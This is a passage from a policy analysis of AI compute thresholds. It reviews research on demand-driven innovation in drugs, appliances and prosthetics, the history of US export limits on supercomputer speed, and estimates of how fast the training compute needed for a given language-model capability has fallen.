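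But the extra money had no detectable effect on earlier stages of research. Animal tests and patent filings for the affected diseases rose no faster than for the others. Companies seem to have run trials of vaccines that were already feasible. Most of the added trials tested combination vaccines, which put several existing vaccines into one shot, although a third or more tested a vaccine against a single disease. The evidence on the early stages is weaker than the evidence on trials, because the data on animal tests were less reliable and scientists patent only a small share of basic vaccine research.

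A later study of a much bigger change in demand reached a similar result. In 2006 Medicare began to cover prescription drugs through a programme called Part D. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found that Part D had no causal effect on biomedical research over the following decade, apart from limited signs that company scientists doing applied work responded.

AI research may divide in a similar way. Some work on making training cheaper gets a known idea to work reliably in very large runs, and some looks for new ideas. If vaccines are a guide, commercial demand would mostly speed up the first kind, at least for some years. But an AI developer can try a new idea in a small training run, without years of animal tests, so the line between early and late research is less sharp than it is for vaccines.

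### Energy prices, cars and cotton

Researchers who study prices test whether inventors try to save an input when it becomes expensive. In the most detailed of these studies, *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) used decades of catalogues from the American retailer Sears to record the price, energy use and capacity of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters.

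Newell and colleagues plotted the cost of making each model of air conditioner with a given cooling power against the energy it uses. The curve slopes down because a model that uses less energy costs more to build. General technical progress shifts the whole curve, so that every model gets cheaper or more efficient. Progress directed at energy flattens the curve, so that saving energy adds less to the cost. Manufacturers can also offer more of the efficient models that existing technology already allows. Newell and colleagues compared these changes with energy prices three years earlier, since redesigning a line of appliances took about that long.

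Newell and colleagues found that energy prices had no significant effect on overall progress but did affect its direction for air conditioners. In 1975, a room air conditioner that used 10% less energy cost about 4% more to make. By their estimate, a 10% rise in the price of electricity reduced that extra cost by about a tenth. They found no effect for water heaters. An earlier version of the paper attributes one-quarter to one-half of the improvement in average energy efficiency over two decades to the rise in energy prices after 1973, and much of the rest would have happened anyway.

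The study has the advantage of measuring efficiency itself, whereas most others count patents. Its main weakness is that the catalogues listed selling prices, so Newell and colleagues had to assume that the retail markup over production cost stayed constant. They also had data from only one retailer. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who expects expensive chips to speed up AI research. For some products, an expensive input changed what manufacturers improved, but it did not make them improve their products faster overall.

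David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used American patents to study the same question. He found a strong link between energy prices and patents for energy-saving technology, as Acemoglu and Linn note. He also found that inventors produced more when they had better earlier inventions to build on, so price was only part of the explanation. His results are hard to compare with those from the Sears catalogues because patents do not show how much energy each invention saved.

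Earlier inventions also matter in the car industry. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared carmakers and parts suppliers that faced different fuel prices because they were active in different countries. Firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more electric and hybrid technology and less for combustion engines. But firms with a long record in combustion engines tended to keep working on them. In Acemoglu's theory this corresponds to a high value of d, the degree to which inventions build on earlier ones of the same kind. AI developers who have spent years learning to train ever larger models may be just as slow to change direction. Aghion and colleagues inferred which fuel prices mattered to each firm from where it had sought patents, a reasonable but imperfect guide to its markets.

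Scarcity can also lead inventors to improve a substitute instead of finding ways to use less of the scarce input. When the American Civil War cut off most of British mills' supply of cotton from the southern states, the mills turned to Indian cotton, which was of lower quality and harder to process. W. Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) describes how inventors developed machinery suited to Indian cotton. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, cite the episode as an example of how fast inventors can respond to a large shock. As the new machines arrived, the price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton recovered to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton had become relatively more plentiful.

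"Necessity Is the Mother of Invention" (Hanlon, 2015) studies British cotton textiles during the American Civil War, which cut the supply of American cotton and left Indian cotton relatively abundant. Inventors responded with machinery suited to Indian cotton, and its price relative to American cotton recovered even though it was still relatively abundant. Acemoglu's theory predicts that an input can become more valuable as its use spreads when the elasticity of substitution between inputs is above 2. Hanlon's evidence is unusually clear because the war had nothing to do with British textile technology, though it covers only one industry and one shock.

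John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson, in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), estimated that the American economy can hardly replace energy with labour or capital in the short run. From national data on output, inputs and prices, they inferred that energy-saving technology improved faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s, while technology that saves labour and capital improved more slowly. The theory of directed technical change predicts this shift when a scarce input has no good substitute. The finding depends on their model of the economy being roughly right.

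Shortages of cotton and energy led to different kinds of invention, and AI could resemble either case. If developers have no substitute for computation, a shortage should push them to save FLOP, as the oil shocks pushed the economy to save energy. If only the best chips are scarce, for example because of export controls, developers may focus on getting more out of weaker chips. That alone would not erode a threshold, because a FLOP counts the same on any chip.

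### Cheaper limbs or better ones

Neither kind of study examines whether a surge in demand leads inventors to make a product cheaper or better, which matters a good deal for AI. Clemens and Rogers studied that choice in the wartime manufacture of artificial limbs, where demand rose suddenly and buyers left good records.

About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the American Civil War with an amputated limb. The First World War left about 300,000 such veterans worldwide, including 4,000 Americans, and American companies supplied many of the artificial limbs for Europe as well as for the American veterans. Clemens and Rogers compared patents for artificial limbs with patents for other medical and mechanical devices before and during each war. To learn what the inventors were trying to improve, they read about 1,200 patents and noted whether each emphasised traits such as low cost, simple construction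 or comfort. They then trained a machine-learning model on these notes and applied it to about 750,000 patents.

Prosthetics patenting rose to about 3.4 times the level predicted from other patent classes during the Civil War, and to about twice the predicted level during the First World War. The number of artificial limb makers in the United States grew from 5 in 1859 to at least 17 in 1865. Clemens and Rogers estimate that the Civil War raised the industry's yearly revenue about 2.7-fold, which puts the elasticity of patenting to revenue slightly above 1. They note this is higher than most long-run estimates, and suggest that inventors react more strongly to a crisis than to slow market growth.

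The surge in artificial limb patents took different forms in the two wars. In the 1850s, the average share of these patents that emphasised low cost, simplicity or easy adjustment to the wearer was about 16%. That share more than doubled during the Civil War, but rose by only about 7 percentage points during the First World War, and by about 4 points when compared with similar patents in other fields.

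Clemens and Rogers attribute the difference to how the government paid. The Union paid low fixed prices, $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and makers could not charge the soldier extra. One leading maker told the government that a leg cost him $150 to produce. He could profit only by cutting that cost below $75, and he would keep every dollar he saved beyond that. In the First World War, by contrast, the most common type of government contract paid the supplier's costs plus a margin.

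How the government pays a maker affects whether cutting costs is profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that an artificial leg costs $70 to make and the government pays a fixed $75. A new design that lowers the cost to $63 raises the maker's profit from $5 to $12. If the government instead pays the maker's costs plus 10%, the same design lowers the profit from $7 to $6.30, so the maker has a reason to avoid it unless it helps to win more orders.

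The Union's payment covered about two-thirds of the pre-war cost of an artificial arm and about three-quarters of the cost of a leg, so arm makers were under more pressure to cut costs. Patents for arms did shift further toward cheap production than patents for legs.

Buyers' priorities also determined which qualities inventors tried to improve. Union soldiers chose their own artificial limbs from a list of approved makers, and inventors paid more attention to comfort. In the First World War, army doctors made the choice and wanted men back at work. Inventors then focused less on comfort in their patents and more on attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking.

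The comparison rests on only two wars, which differed in many ways besides their contracts, and Clemens and Rogers admit they don't know the exact terms on which governments bought limbs in the First World War. The rise in cost-cutting patents is clear when they average the three traits, but weaker for cost alone. Patents also show what inventors tried to do, not whether they succeeded. Artificial limbs probably remained poor, since most Union veterans later took cash when the government offered it in place of a new limb. Patenting fell along with demand after each war.

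Lower prices can encourage invention when they come with much higher demand. Ji and Rogers (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts*, found that after Medicare cut its prices for certain medical devices by 61% over ten years without a comparable increase in demand, companies introduced 25% fewer new products and filed 75% fewer patents. In China, the government demanded large price cuts on new drugs in return for covering the drugs through public insurance, which gave companies many more customers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that this policy increased the number of clinical trials by 0.56 per disease per year.

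The AI market looks more like the Civil War market for artificial limbs. Customers typically pay a fixed monthly fee or a set price per unit of text, so a developer keeps whatever it saves on running the model. It also pays for its own training runs, so it gains from making them cheaper. But customers care about quality and choose among competing models, as the soldiers chose among limbs. Investors might weaken the pressure to cut costs if they judge a company by its best model and are willing to pay for ever larger runs, much as a government does when it reimburses a supplier's costs.

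The choice between cost and quality matters less for a compute threshold, though, than it did for artificial limbs. Making a leg more comfortable did not make it cheaper, whereas an AI developer can usually use the same efficiency gain to build either a better model or a cheaper one. Research aimed purely at quality can therefore still erode a threshold, unless the method works only in very large training runs.

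### Why steady progress takes more and more research

These studies measure how research responds to demand, but more research does not bring proportionally more progress. Computer chips are the best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates how many researchers this required by dividing chip companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also found that research had become less productive in farming and medicine.

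An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings, and in the same four decades or so the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, so the increase in effort does not necessarily mean that progress must soon slow down. In the terms used earlier for algorithmic efficiency, the return to research on chips was about 5, while Tadepalli's estimate for AI efficiency is about 1. By this measure, doubling the efficiency of AI takes far more additional research than doubling the density of chips did.

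The comparison is rough, because transistor density and algorithmic efficiency are different things, and Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, while Tadepalli also had to account for the compute used in experiments. But it helps explain how demand could matter over a long period. Chip companies could afford to keep increasing their research because they kept selling more chips, and AI developers will probably need growing revenue to do the same.

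### What carries over to AI

The evidence supports using demand to predict what AI researchers will work on, but it can't be used to estimate how much a threshold erodes each year. One reason is that most of the studies count patents, drugs or trials, none of which measures FLOP. A hundred patents might cut the compute needed to train a model by 1% or by 90%. Acemoglu and Linn likewise caution that the extra drugs a bigger market attracts may be less useful than the others. Only Newell and colleagues measured how much of the input each product used, and they found that much of the improvement had little to do with prices.

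Most of the studies also measure changes in the direction of research, such as companies doing more research on one drug than on another, or more on saving energy than on something else. If demand for AI shifts researchers from making chatbots more pleasant to use toward making training cheaper, a threshold will erode faster even if the total amount of research stays the same. But a fast-growing industry may already be doing all of these things at once, in which case the effect depends on how much total research grows. The estimates vary widely. If revenue from AI tripled, an elasticity of 1 would mean three times as many inventions, while an elasticity of 0.23 would mean only about 29% more.

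The delays in these industries are much longer than they are likely to be in AI. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and appliance makers needed about three years to redesign a product line. A new training method needs no approval or factory, so a developer can use it in its next run, often within months. Raising money and building data centres may cause more delay than the research does. A faster response isn't necessarily a larger one, but it means a surge in demand could affect a threshold before legislators next review it.

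The table gives the main estimates and the delays that go with them.

| Study | What changed | Size of the response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Size of US drug markets as the population aged | Elasticity of new non-generic drugs about 4 for the potential market and about 1 for the actual market; 0.22 without controls for each period | New drugs arrived as the market grew, or up to five years earlier; research probably began 10 to 20 years ahead |
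| Dubois and colleagues | Expected drug revenue in 14 countries | Elasticity of new active ingredients 0.23 | Not estimated |
| Finkelstein | US policies that made vaccines more profitable | 6 cents of development spending for each extra dollar of yearly revenue | One year for trials, seven or more for approved vaccines |
| Newell and colleagues | Energy prices | A 10% rise cut the extra cost of an efficient room air conditioner by about a tenth; no significant effect on overall progress | Three years, assumed from the time a redesign takes |
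| Clemens and Rogers | Wartime demand for artificial limbs | Elasticity of patents to revenue slightly above 1 in the Civil War | Patents rose from 1862, the year after the war began |

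## An earlier computing threshold: US export controls on fast computers

The closest precedent for an AI compute threshold is an American export rule. From the Cold War into the 2000s, the United States required companies to get a licence before selling computers above a certain speed to countries it distrusted, because fast computers help to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. For much of that time, officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a computer's hardware. AI laws instead count the total operations in a training run, but both kinds of rule use a count of operations as a proxy for danger. Commercial demand also repeatedly brought computers faster than the export limit onto the open market.

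### From 195 to 190,000

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports but did not publish a limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995) recounts that the Commerce Department dealt privately with the few manufacturers and applied the controls to new machines that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. Companies complained that its decisions were arbitrary. In December 1988 the department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, with the threshold at the Cray-1's peak speed of 160 million operations per second. It was still revising that proposal in 1991, when the two governments renegotiated their agreement and adopted a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

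*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limit from there. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. From then on, the table gives the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit until August 2000.

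| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous limit | Months since the previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | 32 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 | 23 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 12 |

The limit rose 974-fold in about ten and a half years, an average of 1.9-fold a year, or a doubling roughly every 13 months. In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the change as nearly a thousandfold in eight years. That works out at 2.4-fold a year, which is too high as a long-run average because the eight years begin just before one increase and end just after another.

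### What overtook each limit

The limit of 195 MTOPS soon covered workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and designers used. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's products exceeded it. His administration wanted to raise it to 2,000 MTOPS but agreed to 1,500 in talks with Japan.

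Manufacturers then began to put several workstation processors into one machine. The market for personal computers was worth $75 billion a year and the market for smaller workstations $30 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for machines with many processors. Processors improved fastest in the largest markets, as the market-size effect predicts, and supercomputer makers started to build machines from the same parts. By 1995 a single-processor workstation was at least as fast as a single-processor supercomputer of the late 1980s. Manufacturers also sold workstations through dealers and resellers, so in many cases no company knew where a machine had ended up.

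Faster and cheaper processors, along with better ways to connect them, then overtook the 7,000 limit. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration noted in 1998 that buyers could get new and used high-performance computers by mail order. In August 2000 manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer running at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and the government set the limit just above it, at 28,000. The limit of 190,000 matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. That server had four times as many processors as the earlier machine, and each was about 1.8 times as fast. So most of the increase in the limit came from officials' decision to treat a much larger machine as an ordinary product. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1991 definition of a supercomputer.

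Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000, and a research centre in India, a third-tier country, had built one. GAO called the system ineffective for this reason. But experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do. In 2001 the Defense Department concluded that clusters were not as capable as single high-performance machines. The limit therefore still made fast computing harder for third-tier countries, though it couldn't prevent it.

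### How officials chose the numbers

The Commerce and Defense departments sponsored the 1995 study to give the limit a firmer basis. Goodman and colleagues reasoned that controls make sense only if some important military problems need fast computers, some hostile country could use the results, and the government can keep the machines from that country. They used these conditions to set a range for the limit. The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that the government could not control or that the countries of concern already had. The upper bound came from the military tasks that needed slightly more speed than that, because a higher limit would let those countries buy computers that could perform them.

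To find the upper bound, they asked the people who ran military programs what was the least powerful computer that could do each job. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, began at about 10,000. Their forecast therefore implied that uncontrollable computers would be able to do both groups of tasks within five years. After that, the limit would serve a purpose only if the military had found more demanding uses for computers.

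Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question in 1998 with a new co-author, Patrick Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, published by CISAC, their centre at Stanford. Its summary calls the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but it was getting harder to find any that were extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that controls could seriously delay.

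GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the 1995 study and the government's use of it. GAO found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that machines below a certain speed were uncontrollable, or for its premise that a product becomes hard to track once companies have sold between 200 and several thousand units. Nor had anyone assessed what China or Russia could do with faster computers, although the government had asked for such an assessment. GAO also found that American companies dominated foreign sales, and that third-tier countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that this test of foreign availability was outdated because computers now moved so easily through world markets. Both had a point, since a machine can reach restricted buyers through dealers even if only American firms make it.

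A 1997 law already required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and it gave agencies ten days to object. To raise that level, the President had to send Congress a report and then wait six months. The report had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security.

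In practice the administration based its increases on availability. Its August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, whereas the 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. In 2002 GAO found that even the evidence on availability was wrong. The President's report had named ten companies that would sell the 32-processor server early that year, but only one, Unisys, was making it. Officials had relied on manufacturers' forecasts. Defense officials told GAO that the market, and what the government thought it could control, had determined the limit. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

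### How far the law lagged

Technical change moved faster than revision for most of the 1990s. The 1996 limit stood for three and a half years, enough time for a nearly tenfold rise at the average pace of 1.9-fold a year. The government then raised the limit five times in two and a half years. Goodman and colleagues had described the cause in 1995, writing that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up, and had recommended a review at least every twelve months.

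The six-month wait was also long, since computers improving at the average pace would become almost 40% faster in that time. When the President raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the new licensing level applied at once, but exporters had to keep reporting sales above 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. By then he had announced a limit of 85,000. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, and the limit announced in January 2002 took effect in March.

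Replacing MTOPS as the unit took much longer than changing the threshold. Experts from government, industry and universities found at a December 1997 meeting that the MTOPS figure could differ from a computer's real performance by a factor of two. The figure depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. GAO urged the government in 2000 to look for a replacement, but the 1997 law was written in terms of MTOPS, and the Commerce Department maintained that only a change in the law could remove the measure.

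The government finally switched in February 2006 to adjusted peak performance, which counts the additions and multiplications a computer can do each second on long (64-bit) numbers. The measure gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillion operations per second). GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials had not documented why they chose that number. After the change, 28 of 29 computers that had needed a licence since 2002 would no longer need one.

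Some experts had wanted the limit to adjust itself, as others now propose for AI thresholds. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested an index. In 2000 GAO described two versions. Under one, from Sandia National Laboratory, the Commerce Department would check every six months which new processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their speed. Under the other, exporters would need a licence for any computer fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful. A government official objected that an index based on sales ignored national security. Either index would have shortened the lag, but only by raising the limit more closely in step with the market.

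### Whether an AI threshold should follow the same path

The US government raised its export limit on computer speed because computers that fast had become common. There is similar pressure to raise AI compute thresholds as more models cross them. But better training methods let models reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold aimed at a particular danger.

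Better methods also affected the export limit because, as Goodman and colleagues observed, the computing power needed for a given task tends to fall as algorithms and software improve. The spread of faster computers did not remove the danger from slower ones. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The limit was already 85,000 and soon rose to 190,000, which let a country buy, without a licence, a machine 19 times as fast as the one the agency worried about. Officials accepted this because they thought they could no longer control such machines. By 2006 the administration was defending the limit as a way to preserve America's technological lead over other countries, and no longer mainly as a way to keep particular weapons tasks out of reach.

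AI regulators face a somewhat different problem. AI laws mainly require testing and reporting, and a regulator can impose these duties on a developer that uses ordinary chips as easily as on one that uses rare ones. Abundant computing therefore does not by itself make a low threshold futile. Regulators would reach something like the 1995 study's lower bound only if the compute needed to train a model with a dangerous capability fell so far that thousands of companies and individuals could afford it and nobody could keep track of them all.

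Lowering a threshold may also be harder politically than raising one. Computer companies pressed for each higher limit because they had products to sell, and the 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. A lower AI threshold would give companies new duties and no new market, so any lag in lowering it could be longer than the lag that exporters complained about. Congress tightened the computer controls only once, with the notification rule of 1997, almost two years after the government had relaxed them. By then exporters had sent computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

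## How fast the training compute for a given capability has fallen

A regulator with a compute threshold needs to know how much training compute a given capability takes with the best current methods, but nobody publishes that figure. Officials who revised the export limit, by contrast, could look up how fast the newest computers ran. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and a new model usually combines a larger training run with better methods, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. Researchers therefore have to estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. Their central estimates of its growth range from less than twofold to ninefold a year, mostly because they have measured different things.

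### Three ways to measure

The most direct way to measure the fall in training compute is to train one model with old methods and another with new ones until both reach the same score, then compare the FLOP used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied this idea to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that by 2019, newer networks could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times fewer FLOP, a halving about every 15 months. The comparison is precise because the researchers know exactly how much compute each run used. But large runs cost too much to repeat, so retraining studies mostly cover small models, and they can include only published methods.

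Researchers can also estimate the trend from models that other people have trained. Suppose a language model from 2020 predicts text as well as one from 2018 but took an eighth of the compute to train. The compute needed has then halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024) estimates the same rate from hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It puts the total gain at about 22,000-fold. Spread evenly over eleven years, that is about 2.5-fold a year, somewhat less than the 2.8-fold implied by a halving every eight months.

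Compute and methods improved together, and developers with the largest budgets tended to have the best methods, so a statistical fit to the trend can attribute gains from compute to methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites work by Parker Whitfill suggesting that correcting for this might cut the estimated total efficiency gain about tenfold, to roughly twofold a year.

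The remaining approach starts with the capabilities of finished models. Researchers estimate how much improvement to expect from extra compute, subtract that from the improvement they observe, and attribute the rest to better methods. That figure includes the effects of everything else a developer does to a model, including the training stages after pretraining, as well as any error in the estimate of compute's effect.

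### Estimating efficiency from test scores

Capability is hard to compare over long periods because the best models soon get nearly every question right on any one benchmark (a standard test for AI models). To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, fitted so that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

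They then assumed that

C = k x ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by an amount d in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of e^(d/k).

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute and little else. They used Meta's Llama families, each of which has models of several sizes built with the same training recipe. Three families with enough data gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives an exponent of 1.77, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, halving roughly every five months.

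These estimates are reasonably consistent. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and better methods accounted for about 0.30 of that. For compute to account for the other 0.25, training runs would have had to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the fourfold annual growth in the compute used to train notable models.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold fall each year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. Across the three families, the range is from no fall to a 50-fold fall. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Each family has only four models, which is little data for estimating k.

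The sixfold estimate follows the most capable model at each date, which isn't always the most compute-efficient one. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models (those with the highest b), the compute needed fell about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. This may be the better guide for a compute threshold, because the developer with the most efficient methods is the most likely to build a dangerous model below it. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which regulators still have to worry about. These models learn from the output of a larger model, so they benefit from compute that their own training run doesn't include.

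A narrower measure gives a slower rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.55-fold a year, which is a halving every nine months. They express the drop as training time, so part of it may come from code that keeps chips busier, which saves hours but not FLOP. They also note that the measure leaves out capabilities that appear after pretraining, which is probably one reason the estimate from test scores is more than twice as high.

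### Gains that appear mainly in large runs

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues thought the saving might well be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21 but lacked the data to check. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally while investigating the sources of the 22,000-fold gain.

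In one study, researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one part of its design or training procedure at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts reduced compute by less than twofold. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer from an older type of network called an LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap, and multiplying gains from separate papers will overstate the total.

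Gundlach and colleagues then added other researchers' estimates for three methods they had not tested themselves: better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The total rose to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The Transformers' advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When the researchers extrapolated the two curves, the gap reached about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, which they estimated at about 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, it was 352-fold even for an early version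 of the Transformer.

The newer design's compute advantage over the older one grows with scale because its loss falls faster as compute increases. The part of the loss above a floor that no model can get below falls roughly in proportion to F^(-x), where F is training compute. If x is larger for the newer design, the factor by which it saves compute is a power of F, so the saving grows with F. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies that the advantage rises about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

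By contrast, removing four of the main design changes made to the Transformer since 2017 lowered its efficiency by nearly the same factor at every size. Changing the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, improved efficiency by a constant factor too.

The other gain that grows with scale comes from dividing compute better between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put relatively little of any extra compute into data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules lead to similar choices in small training runs but diverge in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that by 2023 the newer rule cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. Their figure assumes that developers followed first one rule and then the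 other, which they could not confirm for many models.

The Transformer cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling by 3.7, and the other advances counted by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 10.4 of the 11.7 halvings in compute, or 88%.

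Small developers gained far less. In runs of around 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mostly helped companies with large budgets. If so, average rates of progress overstate how quickly someone with a modest budget can reach a capability that once took a very large run.

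The rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design become 63% more efficient every year simply because developers train them with more compute. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the yearly rate is zero. Every leading language model was already a Transformer when the EU adopted its threshold in 2024, so the reduction in compute from abandoning LSTMs had already happened and can't be repeated.

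These results involve a long extrapolation. The fitted curves begin at 10^16 FLOP, and the compute levels of 2023 are more than a million times higher. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the gain. But they suspect that more careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they tested no methods from after 2023.

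They also ran no experiments on training data, which may be where small developers have gained most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that size, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Loss on a fixed text isn't a fair measure for models trained on different data, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, which made the results noisier.

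If the two savings multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains overlap, which suggests the total is somewhat less. Either way, a training run using a millionth of the compute in the EU's threshold achieved the saving.

The table shows how the estimates compare when each is expressed as a yearly rate.

| Study | What it measured | Period | Total fall in compute | Fall per year | Time to halve |
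|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | FLOP to match AlexNet on images | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others | FLOP for a fixed language-model performance | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | FLOP for a fixed loss, at 2023 compute levels | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.55-fold | 9 months |
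| Patel and Han | FLOP for fixed scores on easy tests, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | Up to 44-fold | Up to 1.9-fold | 13 months or more |
| Ho and colleagues | FLOP for a fixed capability score | To 2025 | | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 5 months |

### How companies probably measure their own progress

Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, thinks scale matters much less when a company compares its methods from one year to the next. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he uses invented numbers to illustrate his guess at how companies calculate their efficiency gains. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 x 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain.

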